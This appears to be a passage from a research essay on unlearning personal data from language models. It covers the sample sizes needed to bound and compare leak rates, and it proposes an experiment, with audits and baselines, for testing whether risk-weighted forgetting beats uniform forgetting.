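If none of ten tested items leaks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is 26%. Jeon and colleagues' largest forget set has 170 items in 17 categories, or ten per category on average, so even a perfect result for social security numbers would be compatible with one in four leaking. The recoverability study tried to remove the social insurance numbers of only five people, which gives a bound of 45%. The bound falls below 5% with about 60 items, if none leaks.

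Asking more questions about the same items doesn't help much. Four phrasings of a question about one person's number are four attempts to extract the same value, and if the first fails, the others often will too. Similarly, three training runs on the same ten numbers still test only ten numbers, not thirty. The repeated runs show how much the result varies between runs, which is useful, but they add little information about numbers outside the test.

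Comparing two methods takes even more items. Suppose that uniform forgetting leaks 3 of 10 social security numbers and risk-weighted forgetting leaks none of another 10. If the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 21% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the leak rate from 10% to 5%, researchers need roughly 430 numbers for each method. Testing both methods on the same numbers would lower this requirement somewhat. No published test of risk weights is close to that size.

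### An experiment that could settle the question

A convincing experiment would start with several thousand invented people and eight or so attributes, from social security and bank account numbers to diagnoses, occupations and genders. With 500 values of each attribute in the forget set and another 500 in the retain set, it could detect a halving of a 10% leak rate. The researchers should vary how often each value appears in the training data, independently of its type. Otherwise a gap in leak rates between social security numbers and genders could just reflect how well the model had learned them before the forgetting step. Any email addresses shouldn't be predictable from names.

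They would then compare three versions of the same unlearning method, preferably one whose loss levels off as the model forgets:

1. Uniform weights, with a carefully tuned learning rate.
2. Risk weights, with ratios of 1.29, 10 and 100 between the most and least harmful attributes.
3. The same weights assigned to the attributes at random, in 19 different ways for each ratio.

Comparing the real assignment of weights with 19 random ones is convenient because, if the risk scores contributed nothing, the real one would beat all 19 only one time in 20. This test is fairly easy to pass, though, because if weights have any effect on what a model forgets, putting the largest ones on the most harmful items should lower harm-weighted leakage. The comparison with uniform weights is harder to pass and matters more to a developer, who wants to know whether risk weighting is worthwhile.

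The researchers need to compare versions that are equally useful. They could save each model at regular intervals and use the last copy that has lost no more than, say, 2% on general knowledge, arithmetic and the retain set. Otherwise, a version might score better just because it trained for longer.

The audits should include paraphrased and reverse questions, prompts with examples, the same amount of further training for every model, and an inspection of the model's internals. Ideally, the auditors wouldn't know which version they were examining. An item should count as leaked if any audit recovers it. The retrained model needs the same audits and the same number of attempts, because some items can be recovered by guessing. There are eight main blood types, for example, so an auditor with eight guesses will always find the right one, whatever the model remembers. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset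 and colleagues, 2026) offers a testbed for a related check of how precisely an unlearning method locates the weights it needs to change.

Testing on invented people isn't enough. Parii and colleagues acknowledge that they trained their models on personal information far more intensively than any normal training run would, and the other experiments with invented data have the same weakness. The researchers should repeat the comparison on identifiers that a model picked up in its original training. This is practical with open models such as OLMo, whose training data anyone can search. The test would mostly cover email addresses, phone numbers and job titles, since nobody should assemble a test set of real social security numbers. Without a retrained model to compare against, the researchers would have to estimate the chance level from similar values that never appeared in the training data.

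The researchers should choose the main measure beforehand, and the obvious choice is harm-weighted residual leakage after the strongest audit. If risk weights reduced this leakage before the audits but not after, the method would only be hiding the dangerous values better. If the weights helped with invented people but not with naturally memorised values, the method would work mainly on recently learned information.

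The experiment would probably find no meaningful difference at UnPII's ratio of 1.29, so the larger ratios are the better test. If even a ratio of 100 did no better than uniform weights when the models were equally useful, developers would have little reason to weight the loss by risk.
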